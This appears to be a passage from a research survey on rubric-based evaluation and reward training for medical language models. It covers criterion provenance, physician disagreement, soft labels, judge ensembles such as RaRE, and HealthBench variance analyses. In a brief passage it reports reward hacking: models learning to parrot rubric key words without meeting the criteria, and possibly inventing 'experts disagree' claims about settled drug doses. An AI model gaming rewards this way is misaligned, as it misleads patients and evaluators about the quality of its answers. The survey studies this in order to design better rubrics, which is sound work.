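In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had physicians write the criteria and then traced them to sources. Fourteen clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals worked with a library of about 40,000 documents. Each of the 6,411 criteria that states a medical claim links to the exact supporting passage, with fields for the issuer, year, version, region, patient group and certainty of the evidence. The strength of the recommendation has a separate field so that it isn't confused with the certainty of the evidence.

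A model audited each criterion and assigned one of three labels: verified, insufficient evidence or applicability mismatch. The last label applies to criteria that cite a sound guideline for the wrong patient, test or country. Physicians reviewed every finding. Where several guidelines addressed the same question, the team compared them, and independent experts decided anything still unclear. The benchmark therefore relies on expert opinion where the guidelines conflict, which is also where contested criteria tend to arise.

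In the cases based on real laboratory reports, the ten models that Zhao and colleagues tested earned on average 37% of the points for applying evidence but only 17% for matching a case to its evidence. To earn the matching points, a model had to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, so the criterion's source in effect became part of the required answer. The prompts asked only for an interpretation of the case, so a correct answer could still lose these points. Zhao and colleagues defend the requirement because a named source lets a clinician check the advice, but they concede that answers based on equivalent foreign guidance may have lost credit.

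Good sourcing didn't end disagreement over verdicts. The kappas for individual physicians averaged 0.81 overall but ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 on the criteria about applying evidence. The links between criteria and sources should let the team find every criterion that a revised guideline affects, but the team hasn't yet tested this on a real revision.

### Training with evidence-based rubrics

In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used rubrics based on evidence-based medicine to train two small Qwen3 models, which answered medical questions by searching a library of research papers, textbooks, Wikipedia articles and guidelines. Clinicians helped design 26 criteria covering five stages: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the conclusion. Software then merged criteria that overlapped, removed those that nearly every answer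 passed or failed, and rewrote those that rarely applied. A medical expert edited the fifteen that remained.

The team compared several rewards. One was given only for correct final answers, and another added a rubric score for the model's whole attempt. FaithMed scores each step separately, so a search is scored on the criteria for searching and compared with other searches made in similar circumstances. The table shows the average accuracy on seven medical tests.

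| Training method | 1.7-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Search, no further training | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Reward for correct answers | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Same, plus rubric score for the whole attempt | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Same, plus rubric score for each step (FaithMed) | 47.8% | 61.2% |

Scoring each step against the rubric raised accuracy by 6.8 and 4.7 points over rewarding correct answers alone. Applying the same criteria to the whole attempt at once added only 0.5 and 0.3 points, so most of the gain depended on giving the reward at the right step. Zhang and colleagues also removed each of the five stages in turn, which lowered the model's rubric score on that stage by 3 to 9 points. They didn't test different criteria with the same step-by-step method, so the study can't show how much the evidence-based content contributed.

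FaithMed's criteria cover how a model uses sources, but come with no sources themselves. One criterion is whether the model puts the most direct or authoritative evidence first, for example by preferring the US Centers for Disease Control's guidance on vaccination schedules to a general background article. That is sensible for an American patient, but a British one follows a different schedule. Another criterion rewards the model for pointing out that its sources conflict, which would favour an answer like C. The tests can't show whether this helps with contested advice, because every question has only one answer marked correct.

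*MedAgent-R1* (2026) also attaches sources to answers rather than to criteria. The model receives the reward for a correct answer only if the evidence it cites supports its claims.

None of these studies separates the effect of provenance from the effect of better criteria. GAPS and the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues each changed the criteria and recorded their sources in the same project, and neither compared scores with and without the provenance fields. A fair test would train two copies of a model on criteria with the same wording and weights, and use the jurisdiction and date fields to switch criteria off for only one copy. A third copy should lose the same number of criteria at random, in case a shorter rubric helps by itself.

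### Whose judgement the source records

A source shows who made a judgement, but the judgement can still be wrong. The collection that splits the Task Force's recommendations into graded claims also includes 395 practices that were standard until randomised trials overturned them. Before the trials, a criterion based on one of these practices could have had a respected issuer, a date and a high grade.

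In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue that medical AI relies too heavily on guidelines and expert opinion, and should learn more from what happens to patients after treatment. They write that guidelines set general professional standards but don't bind doctors professionally or legally. In American law, following a guideline may help a doctor defend a malpractice claim, but departing from one doesn't in itself show malpractice. A model that follows guidelines may therefore give advice that is easy to defend but not best for the patient. Guidelines also take years to write, go out of date, and need decision trees simple enough for people to use.

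Kaul and Khurshid illustrate this with an 87-year-old woman who had heart failure and swollen legs and often missed her medication. Her doctor recognised the swelling as a side effect of one drug, replaced that drug, lowered her diuretic dose and simplified her pills. When Kaul and Khurshid gave the case to OpenEvidence, it produced a plan it described as guideline-directed, which raised the diuretic dose and added two kinds of medicine. A well-sourced criterion such as "increases the diuretic for swelling" would have rewarded that plan even though it missed the cause. One published success can't show how often this happens, but a guideline link alone would not have been enough to reveal the problem.

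Kaul and Khurshid also examined HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark built from clinicians' conversations with a model. They could trace about 86% of its criteria about clinical facts or decisions to a passage in a guideline or similar document. This suggests that recording the sources of such criteria is practical, and that many criteria that look like personal opinion already repeat official advice. Adding a source to those would not change their content. The paper also cites large studies which found that doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Some of these departures are probably due to outdated training, and some may be deliberate, since another study it cites found that doctors may follow guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives.

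Better data on outcomes could correct a guideline that misjudges a treatment's effects, but couldn't settle a disagreement about values.

A criterion's source may itself contain claims without citations. *MedProbeBench* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls medical guidelines neutral and verifiable, and grades models against 50 reference texts from the World Health Organization's classification of tumours. It splits these texts into 5,133 claims, of which only 2,203 (43%) have a citation. The other claims may be sound, but someone who traces a criterion back to one of them will find no cited study and will have to rely on the publisher's authority.

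Even incomplete sourcing lets outsiders question a criterion. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, wrote 184 criteria for five difficult cases and justified each one, citing guidelines "if appropriate". In one case, a patient with a burst aorta needs a transfer to a hospital with vascular surgeons. One criterion requires the answer to say that staff should not attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stops on the way. The stated reason is that few such patients survive, and the paper cites consensus guidance against transferring patients who have already had a cardiac arrest. That guidance supports the criterion only indirectly, because it concerns whether to begin a transfer. A reader who would decide differently can see exactly where to object. Ismail and colleagues also warn that their mostly British and American sources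 may not suit other health systems.

Sourcing is also difficult for judgements such as "if appropriate". Many criteria concern tone, caution or how much to explain, and there is no guideline for how many warnings are too many or when reassurance becomes condescending. If a developer deleted every criterion without a published source, the rubric would stop rewarding clear and considerate answers. The developer could instead accept "author's opinion" as a source, record the author's specialty and country, and calculate how much of a model's score depends on such opinions before using the rubric for training.

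## The view that graders' disagreement should enter the score

Two American medical bodies contradict each other on when to start mammograms. Instead of picking one body's advice or dropping both, a developer could ask a panel of qualified people and score an answer by the share who would pass it. If seven of ten doctors would pass an answer that gives 40 as the starting age, the answer earns 0.7 of the points for that criterion.

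The idea comes from research on annotation, which means labelling texts and images so that models can learn from them. Annotation projects often collect several labels for each item, keep the most common one and discard the rest.

### What a majority vote discards

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) describes experiments in which people read a sentence and chose the medical relation it expressed. One sentence linked gadolinium agents to a disease in patients with kidney failure. Some annotators called the link a cause and others a side effect, and both readings were reasonable. Nobody disagreed about a sentence that plainly called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. The amount of disagreement showed how clear a sentence was, which the winning label alone does not. Even medical experts agreed on only 30% of the sentences. Stricter instructions raised agreement but made annotators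 choose labels they didn't believe in.

Aroyo and Welty also claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". But a drug's maximum dose doesn't change when three graders out of ten misremember it. One can reject the claim and still let graders' disagreement affect the score.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, distinguishes human label variation, meaning plausible differences between labels, from errors such as lapses of attention. She avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that only one view can be right. A majority label works well for "What is the capital of Italy?" and badly for "Is this comment toxic?" The distinction also matters for training data. According to Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, over 30% of the examples in two datasets of human preferences contain disagreement, and pure error explains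 fewer than a quarter of those cases.

*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) traces disagreement to the annotator, the item and the context. For the mammogram question, two doctors may differ over how many false alarms are acceptable, the answer may be vague about what it recommends, or a doctor may decide differently when tired. Only the difference over false alarms is about values, but all three produce the same split vote.

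*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) describes a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images. None agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the images, so a model trained on the majority's labels would learn a set of diagnoses that no single radiologist had made. The paper also cites a study of Parkinson's disease in which raters disagreed in over half of cases and couldn't fully resolve their differences through group discussion.

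### Ways to keep the split

Cabitza and colleagues distinguish weak and strong forms of what they call perspectivism. In the weak form, a project collects many opinions but settles on one label. The ClinAlign rubrics fit this description because they follow the answer that at least two of three physicians preferred. In the strong form, the project keeps all the labels through training and testing.

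The simplest strong method is to store the share of graders who chose each label, known as a soft label. A model can then learn to predict the whole distribution of labels instead of only the most common one. Basile and colleagues report on a 2021 competition with five datasets of text and images, where models that accounted for disagreement nearly always had the best cross-entropy, a measure of how well predicted probabilities match the observed ones. This result is encouraging, but a model trained on how graders split should be better at predicting those splits.

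A rubric's developer must first decide what to ask the graders. HealthBench's physicians judged only whether a reply met a criterion. To capture a dispute over values, the developer would have to ask graders whether the criterion should count, or let them judge the reply without it.

The developer also needs enough graders. Borgohain and Mariathas found a median of two physicians per case in HealthBench's data, and with two people the share favouring one side can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If 70% of doctors favour one side, two doctors chosen at random will agree 58% of the time, and in those cases their verdicts won't show the dispute. Aroyo and Welty needed about 15 people per sentence before the distribution settled, and they expected the number to vary between fields. Fifteen doctors for each of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria would mean about 728,000 verdicts, 12 times as many as OpenAI collected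 for its check of the judge.

Even an accurate share mixes different things. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) writes grader i's view of item j as

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

where μⱼ is the part all graders share and δᵢⱼ is that grader's own interpretation. The label the grader actually gives adds measurement error on top. A 7–3 split could come from three doctors with different values or from three who misread the answer. Asking the same doctors again some weeks later would help to tell these apart.

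Another method models each grader separately, which requires a record of who gave which label. This preserves patterns that are lost in the share. Suppose ten American doctors all choose 40 and ten British doctors all choose 50. The share is 0.5, which looks like general uncertainty, though each group agrees internally. Basile and colleagues describe a polarisation index that detects such cases by comparing agreement within groups to agreement between them. In this example, a criterion that depends on the user's country would probably be better than a half-point for everyone.

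Once a model can predict individual graders' verdicts, a developer can choose a jury of graders whose predicted verdicts to use. For a question about screening, the jury might include radiologists, family doctors and women in their forties. Choosing the jury is also a value judgement, but it is a visible one, whereas an ordinary majority vote relies on whoever was available to label the data. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) warns that crowd workers are mostly young, so they can outvote older people even on questions about ageing.

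The opposite approach is to drop disputed items. Plank notes that this wastes data and can make a model worse. Basile and colleagues object that it improves scores by hiding how difficult the task is. In HealthBench, this approach would remove the 22.5% of cases on which physicians disagreed. Still, dropping disputed items has produced one of the better recent results in training with rubrics.

### RaRE

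Liu, Harrington and colleagues at UC Berkeley (2026) began *Judging the Judges* by showing how much scores depend on the judge. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, on medical and science rubrics published by Gunjal and colleagues. With the same rubrics, five different judge models produced HealthBench scores ranging from 29.6% to 33.9%, compared with 25.7% for the untrained model.

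The team's own method, RaRE (Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles), uses two judges. Each reads the question, the answer and the whole rubric, and returns one mark from 1 to 5. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and some companies let customers see these figures. RaRE reads the probabilities at the point where the judge gives its mark. If p(k) is the probability of mark k, then

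expected mark E = Σ k · p(k)

variance V = Σ (k − E)² · p(k)

confidence c = 1 ÷ (1 + V)

reward = (c₁E₁ + c₂E₂) ÷ (c₁ + c₂) ÷ 5

For example, suppose one judge assigns all its probability to a mark of 4. Its expected mark is 4, its variance 0 and its confidence 1. The other judge assigns equal probability to 2 and 4, which gives an expected mark of 3, a variance of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. The reward is 0.73, compared with 0.70 for a plain average, because the first judge's mark gets more weight.

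RaRE then divides the gap between the judges' marks by 4, the largest gap possible, and drops the answer if the result exceeds a threshold. On medical questions the threshold was 0.30, or 1.2 marks, so RaRE would keep the answer in the example. When RaRE drops an answer, it replaces that answer's reward with the average reward for the other answers to the same question, so GRPO neither reinforces nor discourages the dropped answer.

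The model wrote eight answers to each question during training. The table shows its scores on the English part of HealthBench.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-4B-Base) | 25.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite alone | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 33.9% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average with dropping | 34.7% |
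| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted with dropping (RaRE) | 36.4% |

Neither averaging nor confidence weighting beat the best single judge until the team added dropping. With dropping, switching from whole-number to confidence-weighted marks raised the result for the DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini pair from 29.5% to 36.4%. On a sample of 1,000 conversations, two simpler formulas for confidence, which relied on the probability of each judge's most likely mark, left the model worse than before training.

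GPT-4o-mini also graded the final test, which might have favoured models trained on its marks. A judge from another company, GLM-5.3-Flash, still ranked RaRE first, with 35.5% against 33.2% for the runner-up. The fees for the two training judges came to $4.46. Using the larger GPT-4o alone cost about four times as much and produced a lower score.

The gain is less certain than it appears from the table. When Liu and colleagues varied the threshold for the Gemini and DeepSeek pair, the score on the 1,000-conversation sample was 30.1% at 0.25, 33.0% at 0.30 and 27.3% at 0.35. Moving from 0.30 to 0.35 changed how only about 3% of the answers were treated, so chance differences between training runs may partly explain the drop of nearly six points. The team repeated its science runs five times, and RaRE's lead over the best single judge on GPQA-Diamond (41.2% against 40.6%) wasn't statistically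 significant.

### Two judges reading the same rubric

RaRE is meant to make the reward more reliable. Liu and colleagues don't claim that it settles disputes over values, and one of their examples shows why it couldn't. A training question asks whether anyone may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric requires a clear statement that no one may. The model answered that overriding her could be justified. GPT-4o-mini scored this answer 4.99 out of 5 and a newer DeepSeek model scored it 1.96, so RaRE dropped the answer.

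The gap between the marks is not evidence that the judges disagreed about that criterion, though informed people could well dispute it. Both judges had the same instruction, and only DeepSeek enforced it. In four training runs with this pair, RaRE dropped about a quarter of 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o-mini had marked 99.61% of the dropped answers higher than DeepSeek had. If the gap came from different ethical views, each judge would probably have been the more generous on some of the answers. Because the gap almost always runs in the same direction, it looks like leniency, which is how Liu and colleagues interpret it.

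If GPT-4o-mini had been as strict as DeepSeek, both would have given a low mark, RaRE would have kept the answer, and training would have pushed the model towards the rubric writer's opinion. More reliable judges would therefore enforce a contested criterion more consistently.

If a developer removes the disputed criterion and lets the judges use their own opinions, two models can still agree because they learned the same norm. If most of the medical advice in their training data is American, both may favour 40, and a British doctor's objection would never appear as disagreement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves shared biases in place. A judge's probabilities also don't show how doctors would vote. A judge can assign 99% probability to a mark that a third of doctors would reject, and *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) notes that distributions from language models only partly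 match human disagreement.

Dropping answers causes another problem when the dispute is real. Suppose the model begins by recommending 40 in seven answers out of eight, and the judges disagree about every answer that names an age. If those answers are dropped, they can't change what the model recommends, so it will probably go on recommending 40. That recommendation comes from its earlier training, though the developer may believe the system is now neutral. Liu and colleagues raise a related worry, that dropping could discard an answer in which only one judge has correctly spotted a danger.

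### Seventy per cent for A, thirty per cent for B

Human graders would bring real differences of opinion into the reward, but averaging their votes has a problem of its own. Suppose 70% of doctors pass only Answer A, which says to start at 40, and 30% pass only Answer B, which gives 50. The reward for each answer is the share of doctors who pass it. If the model gives A with probability q and B otherwise, its average reward is

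0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

| How often the model gives A | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.70 |

Each extra A raises the reward, so the best policy is to give A every time. The minority's votes lower the reward, but the best policy is the same as under a majority vote. In a group of only As and Bs, standard GRPO cancels even this reduction, just as it cancels a cut in a criterion's weight.

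Many training methods also penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Shan and Shao give the objective as the expected reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved. At the optimum, training multiplies the original odds of A over B by e^(0.4/β). With β at 0.1, a model that began by giving A and B equally often would end up giving A about 98% of the time. Liu and colleagues set β to zero.

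Soft labels work differently in the older research because the objective is to predict the votes. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probability for A is exactly 0.7. Xu and colleagues suggest a similar measure for chatbots, based on how closely the distribution of a model's answers matches that of people's answers. A chatbot that matched perfectly would tell seven women in ten to start at 40 and the other three to wait until 50. Its answers as a whole would represent the profession, but each woman would hear one opinion without knowing there was another.

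The reward for Answer C, which explains the disagreement, depends on how many doctors pass it. If 80% do, C beats A and averaging works well. Doctors who judge freely might pass it at that rate, but doctors or models can't if they work from a rubric that credits only one starting age.

Shan and Shao's survey describes a more elaborate reward, averaged over many plausible rubrics, and classes its benefits as a hypothesis that still needs testing. In the mammogram example, if 70% of the rubrics give seven points for 40 and 30% give them for 50, Answer A averages 0.66, Answer C 0.53 and Answer B 0.47. C moves ahead of B but stays behind A. At an even split, A and B each average 0.57 and C still has 0.53. No split puts C first, because none of the rubrics gives points for reporting the dispute.

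More sophisticated ways of combining verdicts can share this weakness. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model from the theory of testing to estimate an answer's quality from its pattern of verdicts, instead of adding up points. This method scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO across four sets of tasks. It assumes that meeting any criterion is evidence of the same underlying quality, but some doctors would treat "Recommends starting at 40" as evidence of a better answer and others as evidence of a worse one.

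Changing the objective can help more than refining the average. Xu and colleagues mention training methods that maximise the reward of the worst-served group. Suppose the 70% group gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, the 30% group does the reverse, and both give C 0.6. The average favours A, at 0.7. The worst-served group's reward is 0 under A or B and 0.6 under C, so this rule favours C. It also gives small groups a lot of power. If a few graders believed that mammograms never help anyone, the model would have to satisfy them too, unless the developer had a reason to leave them out.

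### Rewarding an answer for reporting the dispute

A developer who wants answers like C can ask for them in the rubric. In the mammogram rubric, the developer could replace the seven-point criterion with "explains that medical bodies recommend different starting ages, and says what they recommend". Answer C would then earn 15 of 15 points, while A and B would earn 5 each. Graders would no longer have to agree about when screening should start, only about whether the answer describes the disagreement correctly, and they can settle most of that by checking guidelines from both sides.

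A response can report a dispute and still give the recommendation that some users want. Xu and colleagues compare the situation with a court, which must issue one binding ruling but can publish the dissenting judges' opinions beside it. A rubric could likewise give points for a recommendation suited to the woman's circumstances and further points for stating the main opposing view.

The obvious objection is that counting disagreement in the score invites false balance, presenting a fringe opinion as though it had equal support. Some people still say the measles vaccine causes autism, although large studies have found no link. A general criterion like "mentions that opinions differ" would reward an answer for giving the two sides equal space. A parent might conclude that the question is open, which is worse than hearing only the majority view.

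Training could make models more likely to invent disputes. Shan and Shao describe models that learn to repeat a rubric's key words without meeting its requirements. A model rewarded for reporting disputes might start adding "experts disagree" to answers about drug doses. Testers could easily miss this if the rubrics for those questions had no penalty for inventing a dispute.

More precise criteria can reduce both risks. The mammogram criterion could require the answer to name the organizations on each side and explain why they disagree, which an empty phrase wouldn't satisfy. A negative criterion could deduct points for presenting a settled question as open. Using both criteria requires somebody to decide which questions are settled.

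Graders' votes may be more useful for that decision than as a direct reward. A developer could poll doctors on each normative criterion and ask that the answer mention the dispute only where a substantial minority dissents, as in a 7–3 split but not a 99–1 split. The developer would choose the cut-off, and the result would depend on which doctors voted, as it does with HealthBench's consensus filter.

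## What physicians disagree about when they grade the same answer

Two doctors might read the same reply about mammograms and disagree about whether it meets the criterion "explains benefits and harms". They may have different values, and one of them may think any answer that skips overdiagnosis is misleading. They may have made different guesses about the woman's age because the conversation leaves it out. Or one of them may have been tired and would give the opposite verdict next week. A developer who knew the cause would know whether to reconsider the criterion, add the missing fact to the conversation or collect more verdicts.

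Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the cause of physicians' disagreement in the 60,896 verdicts from OpenAI's check of HealthBench's judge. Each case pairs one reply with one of the 34 consensus criteria, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

### Dividing up the variation

If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the variance of the verdicts measures how much they differ. It is 0 when all verdicts are the same and 0.25 when exactly half are "met". In HealthBench it is about 0.18. Borgohain and Mariathas divided that variance into three parts.

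| Source of variation | Share of the variance | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others overall |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Replies meet some criteria more often than others |
| Residual | 81.8% | Everything else |

Physicians who are strict or lenient about everything cause little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the share of disputed cases changed by only 0.06 percentage points. They also found no effect from physicians grading within their own specialty, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician received.

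The large residual is harder to interpret. Borgohain and Mariathas describe it as two kinds of noise, using terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors. Pattern noise is a physician's particular reaction to a particular case. Occasion noise is the difference between one physician's verdicts on the same case on different days. No physician graded the same case twice, so the two can't be separated with this data.

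The residual includes more than disagreement because the calculation has no separate term for the reply. If both physicians pass a good reply and both fail a bad one, the difference between the replies is counted in the residual too. The published figures allow a rough correction. Two verdicts on the same case differ about 22% of the time, which corresponds to a variance of about 0.11, half the rate of disagreement. After subtracting the variance due to physicians' general strictness, disagreement over particular cases accounts for about 58% of the total variance. About another 23% comes from differences between cases that the graders saw the same way.

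The low share of variance attributed to physicians doesn't rule out differences in values either. Suppose two doctors grade 100 replies about mammograms, half of which recommend starting at 40 and half at 50. One doctor passes only the replies that recommend 40, and the other does the opposite. Each passes 50 replies, so neither is stricter and the physician share is zero. Yet they disagree about all 100 replies, always for the same reason. A variance decomposition would put all of this disagreement in the residual, where it would look like pattern noise.

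### What predicts a split

Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort the requirements in the criteria into factual, procedural and normative, to see whether opinions built into the criteria cause disputes. By majority vote, 70.3% were normative. The models agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Gemini classed about 71% of the requirements as normative, and Claude classed 91%.

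Physicians disagreed more often about criteria with more normative content, and the link was statistically significant. But normative content, criterion length and reply length together explained only 1.2% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

Missing information had a larger effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had agreed on tags for the kind of uncertainty in some of the conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas compared the rates of disagreement.

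| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed | Odds of a dispute, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | |
| Medical knowledge itself is uncertain | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 times |
| Context is missing or the phrasing is ambiguous | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 times |

The odds are the number of disputed cases for each undisputed one. They were about 0.15 with no uncertainty and 0.39 with missing context or ambiguous phrasing, which gives the ratio of 2.55. Another set of tags also showed more disagreement when context was missing. Physicians disputed 35.3% of cases with too little context in the conversation and 25.8% of those with enough.

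Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that gaps in information contribute more to disagreement than real medical ambiguity does. Their conclusion fits the figures, but the uncertainty tags explained only 3.4% of the variation, and most of the disagreement remains unexplained. A statistical model that used the length and wording of each case could barely predict disputes (AUC 0.58, where 0.5 is chance), and one that used a numerical representation of the full text did no better than chance.

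The finding about medical uncertainty may also be narrower than it sounds. Physicians disputed 19.2% of cases across the table's three rows. Borgohain and Mariathas report exactly the same rate for HealthBench's hedging criteria, so the tagged cases probably all come from that theme. If so, the physicians were judging whether a reply expressed the right amount of uncertainty. Doctors who would advise a 42-year-old woman differently can still agree that a reply presents the evidence as mixed.

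### What the figures support

Someone who trusts expert-written criteria can point out that physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, that how strict each physician was made little difference, and that more detailed conversations would probably remove some of the disputes. This would suggest that incomplete questions are a bigger problem for HealthBench than biased criteria.

The effect of missing context also supports recording each criterion's source and jurisdiction, since a user's country is the kind of fact that conversations omit. But the tags don't show which facts were missing, and nobody has tested whether adding the country would have settled the disputes. Borgohain and Mariathas found that accounting for HealthBench's existing labels for theme and type of criterion left the residual almost unchanged, but those labels don't record where a criterion came from.

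People who want graders' disagreement to affect the score can cite the same 22.5% as information lost when only a single verdict is recorded. If the splits come from differing value judgements, a developer can learn something about the profession from the share of "met" verdicts. But a reward based on two physicians' verdicts is partly random if physicians are merely inconsistent.

The link between normative wording and disputes gives some support for removing contested criteria, but it is weak. Deleting every normative requirement would remove about 70% of the content of the consensus criteria to address a factor that explains around 1% of the disagreement.

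### Disputing a verdict and disputing a criterion

HealthBench's graders gave no opinion on the criteria, although all these arguments depend on the assumption that disagreement over verdicts reveals disagreement over the criteria. Kaul and Khurshid note that a consensus had already established that each criterion was relevant to the question.

The two kinds of dispute can occur separately, as examples from the mammogram rubric show.

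| | Physicians agree that the criterion is right | Physicians disagree about the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| **They give the same verdict** | "Asks about family history", and the reply asks | "Recommends starting screening at 40", and the reply does |
| **They give different verdicts** | "Explains benefits and harms", and the reply names only one harm | "Recommends starting screening at 40", and the reply mentions that advice without endorsing it |

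An American and a British doctor who read Answer A would both mark the criterion "recommends starting screening at 40" as met. HealthBench's data would count this as perfect agreement, even if the British doctor thought the criterion rewarded the wrong advice.

Clearer wording can make disagreements over values harder to notice. In *RubricsTree* (2026), which tests health assistants, an automated grader using narrow yes-or-no criteria agreed much better with six experts (kappa 0.79) than one using broad principles (kappa 0.43). Narrow criteria leave graders less room to bring in their own opinions. If a developer rewrote "gives appropriate advice about screening" as "recommends starting at 40", graders would probably agree more often, but only because the developer had made the disputed choice for them.

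When a criterion is vague, a grader's values can affect the verdict. Whether a reply hedges "enough" depends partly on how much uncertainty the grader thinks a patient should hear about. Some of the 22.5% may therefore reflect differences in values, but the figure can't be used to estimate how many criteria are contested.

The choice of criteria makes the data even less suitable for that purpose. All 34 criteria had already passed HealthBench's majority vote, and few doctors object to advice like sending a patient with chest pain to hospital. The data leaves out the criteria written for individual conversations, which are more likely to specify a starting age or a drug.

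Most cases (94.1%) had only two graders, which is also too few to show how divided physicians are. A disagreement rate of about 22.5% could arise if, on every case, 87% of physicians would give one verdict and 13% the other, perhaps through ordinary carelessness. It could also arise if physicians were unanimous on 55% of the cases and evenly split on the other 45%. With one pair of verdicts per case, both situations produce the same overall rate.

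A rate of disagreement also cannot detect an opinion that all the graders share. If every physician on a panel learned to recommend annual check-ups, they would all pass a reply that does so, even though a doctor trained elsewhere might object. The tags for medical uncertainty have the same weakness, because physicians assigned them by consensus. If a question is open internationally but seems settled to the physicians tagging it, they would tag it as having no uncertainty.

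### How much could be inconsistency

Physicians disagree even when values should matter little. Kaul and Khurshid looked at HealthBench's criterion that an answer contains no factually incorrect information. Two clinicians graded each of 5,105 answers and disagreed on 1,258, or 25%. The counts imply a chance-corrected agreement of only about 0.26. Some of these disagreements could involve values, since a British doctor might count "you should start at 40" as a factual error. But many probably arose because one clinician noticed a mistake that the other missed, or because the two had different views of how large an inaccuracy must be to count.

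Kaul and Khurshid use these answers to show how little agreement reveals about accuracy. GPT-4.1 agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Even if every verdict shared by both clinicians and GPT-4.1 was right, GPT-4.1 could have been right on anywhere from 66% to 100% of the answers, depending on who was right in the remaining cases.

Researchers in other fields of medicine have measured inconsistency more directly. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of pathologists reading breast biopsies in which concordance was 75.3% overall but only 48% for atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells. In another study they cite, pathologists who looked at the same biopsy twice repeated their diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time. The studies measured slightly different things, but the similar figures suggest that much of the disagreement about atypia comes from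 individual pathologists changing their minds.

Psychiatry offers a less clear comparison. In the field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, agreement on major depression had a kappa of only 0.28, despite written diagnostic criteria. Two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, so the patient may have told them different things or felt better by the second interview. The low agreement could therefore reflect missing information as well as inconsistency. Still, the trials show that two professionals can use the same checklist and reach different results.

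Borgohain and Mariathas use the pathology figures to suggest that occasion noise could account for 20% to 40% of HealthBench's residual, though they acknowledge this is a guess. Physicians may also be more consistent when grading a chatbot's reply against a written criterion than pathologists are when reading biopsy slides.

### Asking experts about the criteria

A few studies have asked experts to accept or reject the criteria themselves. The largest is outside medicine. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) collected 19,356 criteria for questions about law and finance, written by qualified professionals. Experts who had not written the task then marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", depending on whether it was well constructed, accurate and relevant, and gave a short reason. They agreed with 93.9%. Rubrics averaged about 18 criteria, so the experts rejected roughly one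 per rubric.

When two experts in *PRBench* instead judged whether models' answers met the criteria, on 101 of the tasks, their kappa was only 0.59. The experts approved nearly all the criteria but still disagreed fairly often about how to apply them. The 93.9% figure isn't directly comparable with the kappa because it isn't corrected for chance. Still, the two figures fit the idea that many disputed verdicts have little to do with the merits of the criterion.

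The high approval rate has other possible explanations too. A second expert had already reviewed and edited each rubric, and Akyürek and colleagues encouraged question writers to mention the relevant jurisdiction, partly to reduce subjectivity. Approving a colleague's criterion is also easier than writing the same one independently. A British doctor might accept "recommends starting at 40" because it seems reasonable for an American patient, or just to be polite.

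Zhu, Xia and colleagues (*ConRub-Med*, 2026) asked two medical experts whether rewarding each criterion would be medically correct, safe and not misleading, which is almost the right question. The experts separately examined 272 model-written criteria for 17 questions. Half the criteria had passed a filter that kept only points proposed by three different models. Both experts accepted all of these and 98.5% of the rest.

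The two experts gave the same answer on 99.3% of the criteria, yet their kappa was 0.50. The published percentages show that each expert rejected two of the 272 criteria, with only one rejected by both. When rejections are this rare, a single difference has a large effect on kappa, so neither figure is much evidence of how experts handle contested criteria. The two experts disagreed more about clinical relevance, or whether a criterion would materially improve the answer, and differed on 7% of the criteria. Checking only for medical errors would miss these disputes about what deserves credit.

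The questions came from the largely exam-style medical set in *Rubrics as Rewards*, so national guidelines probably conflict on few of them. Zhu and colleagues also recruited only two experts, and a wider panel could reject criteria that both accepted.

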